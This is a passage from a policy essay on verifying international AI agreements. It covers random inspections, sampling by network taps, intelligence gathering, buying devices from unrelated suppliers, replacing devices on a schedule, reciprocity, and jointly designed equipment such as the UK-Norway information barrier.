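For AI, random selection would suit network taps and sensors, which factories would make in large numbers. Baker and colleagues think that precise monitoring might take one device for every AI chip, or millions in all, so an inspector could dismantle hundreds and hardly add to the cost. Most of these devices do not exist yet. Testing them on site without the host's knowledge would also be hard. MacArthur and colleagues see no easy way to put a known radioactive source into a detector without the host knowing which source it is. An inspector testing whether a sensor detects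 an undeclared job would have much the same problem, because the state's staff run the machines.

Inspectors can also make their timing unpredictable. Iraq planned to build a bomb in the months after a scheduled visit. If inspectors come twice a year on known dates, a violation that takes five months can fit between visits. If the two visits come at random times instead, the probability that at least one falls within those five months is 1 − (7/12)², or 66 percent. With four random visits a year, it is 88 percent.

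A state could stop a forbidden training run at short notice, whereas Iraq had to move heavy magnets on trucks, so surprise visits to data centres would work better if they led inspectors to records that the state could not erase. Norway and the United Kingdom also warn that improvised visits are unlikely to be very useful, because a cautious host will impose heavy restrictions on them. The inspector could therefore settle the procedure in advance and keep only the date secret.

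Random sampling of data avoids much of this trouble because nobody has to enter the building. According to Baker and colleagues, a network tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so taps would have to sample anyway. If a tap kept a random 0.1 percent of transfers and an undeclared job made 10,000 of them, the probability of recording at least one would exceed 99.99 percent. The inspector would then have to recognise what the tap had recorded, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

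An inspected state can examine foreign intelligence less than any other layer of verification. Suppose the state's best way to cheat carries a 10 percent risk of detection from the layers it knows about, and it complies if the total risk is at least one-third. An independent hidden layer then deters it if it believes that layer would catch it at least 26 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.74 is about one-third. Because compliance depends on what the state believes, an excellent spy network that it underestimates would catch violations without preventing them.

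Governments already run intelligence networks, so intelligence gathering is the most developed of these measures. However, a government that reveals how it learned of a violation may lose the source, and if it does not, it will struggle to convince third countries. Baker and colleagues think a third country might still trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has its own reasons to do so. They also point out that better security for AI systems would protect them from theft but make it harder to use cyber-espionage for verification.

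### Making a flaw matter less

The inspector can also accept that the state will find some flaws, and limit what it can do with them. One way is to buy the equipment for redundant layers from unrelated suppliers. Suppose there are three such layers, as in the earlier toy model, and each catches a violation with probability 0.6 if it is sound and 0.06 if the state can exploit a flaw in it. Suppose also that a supplier's product has a 30 percent chance of such a flaw, and that the state knows whether it does.

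If all three layers use the same supplier, the state can defeat all of them in 30 percent of cases. Its risk is then 17 percent, and it cheats. If the layers use three unrelated suppliers, the state needs a flaw in each product, because flaws in only two would leave it with a 65 percent risk. All three products are flawed in only 0.3³, or about 3 percent, of cases. Counting the resources needed to exploit three different flaws would make the difference larger.

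An inspector can use the same principle for her own analysis. Baker and colleagues suggest that she run a calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers. The comparison would reveal a backdoor in one device unless the suppliers had coordinated.

Unrelated suppliers may be hard to find. Daley describes the supply chain for advanced chips as concentrated, and two brands of monitoring device could easily depend on the same factory. The inspector and the inspected state each want suppliers that the other can't influence, so both may end up looking to companies in other countries. The state would also have to check three designs for hidden spying functions instead of one, and a state with few specialists might reasonably object.

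Inspectors could also limit the damage by replacing equipment. Taps and sensors are separate from the AI chips, so inspectors could replace them without the huge cost of replacing the chips. If a flaw turns up in the chips, Baker and colleagues suggest relying on other methods or cancelling the secret keys the chips use to sign their records, so that inspectors no longer trust those records.

Regularly replacing a device with a new design would help even if the inspector knew of no flaw in the old one. Suppose the state's engineers have a 20 percent chance each year of finding a usable flaw in a design if they have not already found one, and that each new design shares no flaws with the old one. The state would then know of a flaw about 60 percent of the time if the inspector changed the design every ten years, 40 percent if every five years, and 19 percent if every two.

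A fixed replacement schedule also hides which flaws the inspector has found. If she replaced only devices she had found to be defective, the state could infer from each replacement which flaws she had discovered, and from each device she left in place that its flaws were probably still secret. But every new design would need new checks by both sides. Norway and the United Kingdom say that satisfying both parties that a device is genuine, and then guarding it, is elaborate and time-consuming, so a two-year cycle may be too short.

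### Reciprocity

Most arms control treaties are reciprocal, so each party is both host and inspector. MacArthur and colleagues expect this to discourage a host from abusing its position, because it will be the inspector on the next visit. Reciprocity also spreads knowledge. If the United States and China monitored each other with the same network tap, engineers in both countries could take it apart, run it in their own data centres and learn where it fails.

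It is unclear whether the two states would tell each other about flaws they find in a shared device. A state that keeps quiet about a flaw can use it to cheat, a benefit of *a*, but its rival may be using it too, a harm of *b*. If the state reports the flaw, the two sides repair the device and neither gains. Reporting is better if *pb* is greater than *a*, where *p* is the probability that the rival also knows about the flaw. If *b* is twice *a*, for example, the state should report when it thinks the rival is more likely than not to know.

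Reciprocal reporting of weak points works best between countries with similar technical skills. If one side is confident that its engineers are far better than the other's, it has little reason to report the weak points it finds.

A country that studies shared equipment at home learns nothing specific about its rival's domestic chips, buildings or staff. American engineers can learn the margin of error of a power sensor in an American data centre, and some of what they learn will apply in China. But this work can't show them how efficiently a Chinese company's software uses a Chinese chip, whether that chip contains a backdoor, or how loyal the staff are. As taps and sensors improve, a state that wants to cheat has more reason to look for an advantage in what it does not share.

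An international inspectorate would gain less from reciprocity than a rival state would, because it has no data centres and would depend on its members to pass on what they found. Baker and colleagues note that states may more readily trust a third party to act in good faith, but that a third party would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a possible compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

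### Equipment that both sides build

Several of these measures depend on devices that both sides have helped to design. The UK-Norway Initiative built one, called an information barrier. It records the gamma radiation from plutonium, calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, and shows inspectors only whether that ratio exceeds an agreed threshold. Inspectors can then confirm that the plutonium is weapons-grade without learning its exact composition.

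The team kept the device small and built its electronics from ordinary commercial parts. It wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level code close to the machine's own instructions, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. It tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. But in 2015, eight years after the work began, Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool and said operational use would be challenging, although the two governments were friendly and the device had one narrow function.

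Proposals for AI differ on how soon rivals could do something similar. Harack and colleagues think that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart also list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that must start early. They argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, although the state's knowledge of its own buildings helps it most during inspections. In the joint US-Chinese paper, Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries might advance research that both would trust, and want to prepare for AI systems that could require more ambitious checks.

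"AI safety in parallel", a more modest proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that binding agreements between the two countries are probably impossible for now, so each should make progress separately. Parallel work would let each side test equipment and train inspectors. But it would do little about flaws in a device that only one side had designed, because the other side would not have studied it.

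In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong objects that safety assessments of advanced American models rely mainly on standards that US institutions wrote for US companies' products. The Chinese government would probably be even more suspicious of a secret test if Chinese experts had no part in writing it.

Daley wants joint testing to start before governments settle their negotiating positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the treaty banning nuclear tests. He thinks AI is moving too fast for two decades of preparation, and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. Each round would measure what a verification system detects, what it leaks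 and how quickly it gives a warning.
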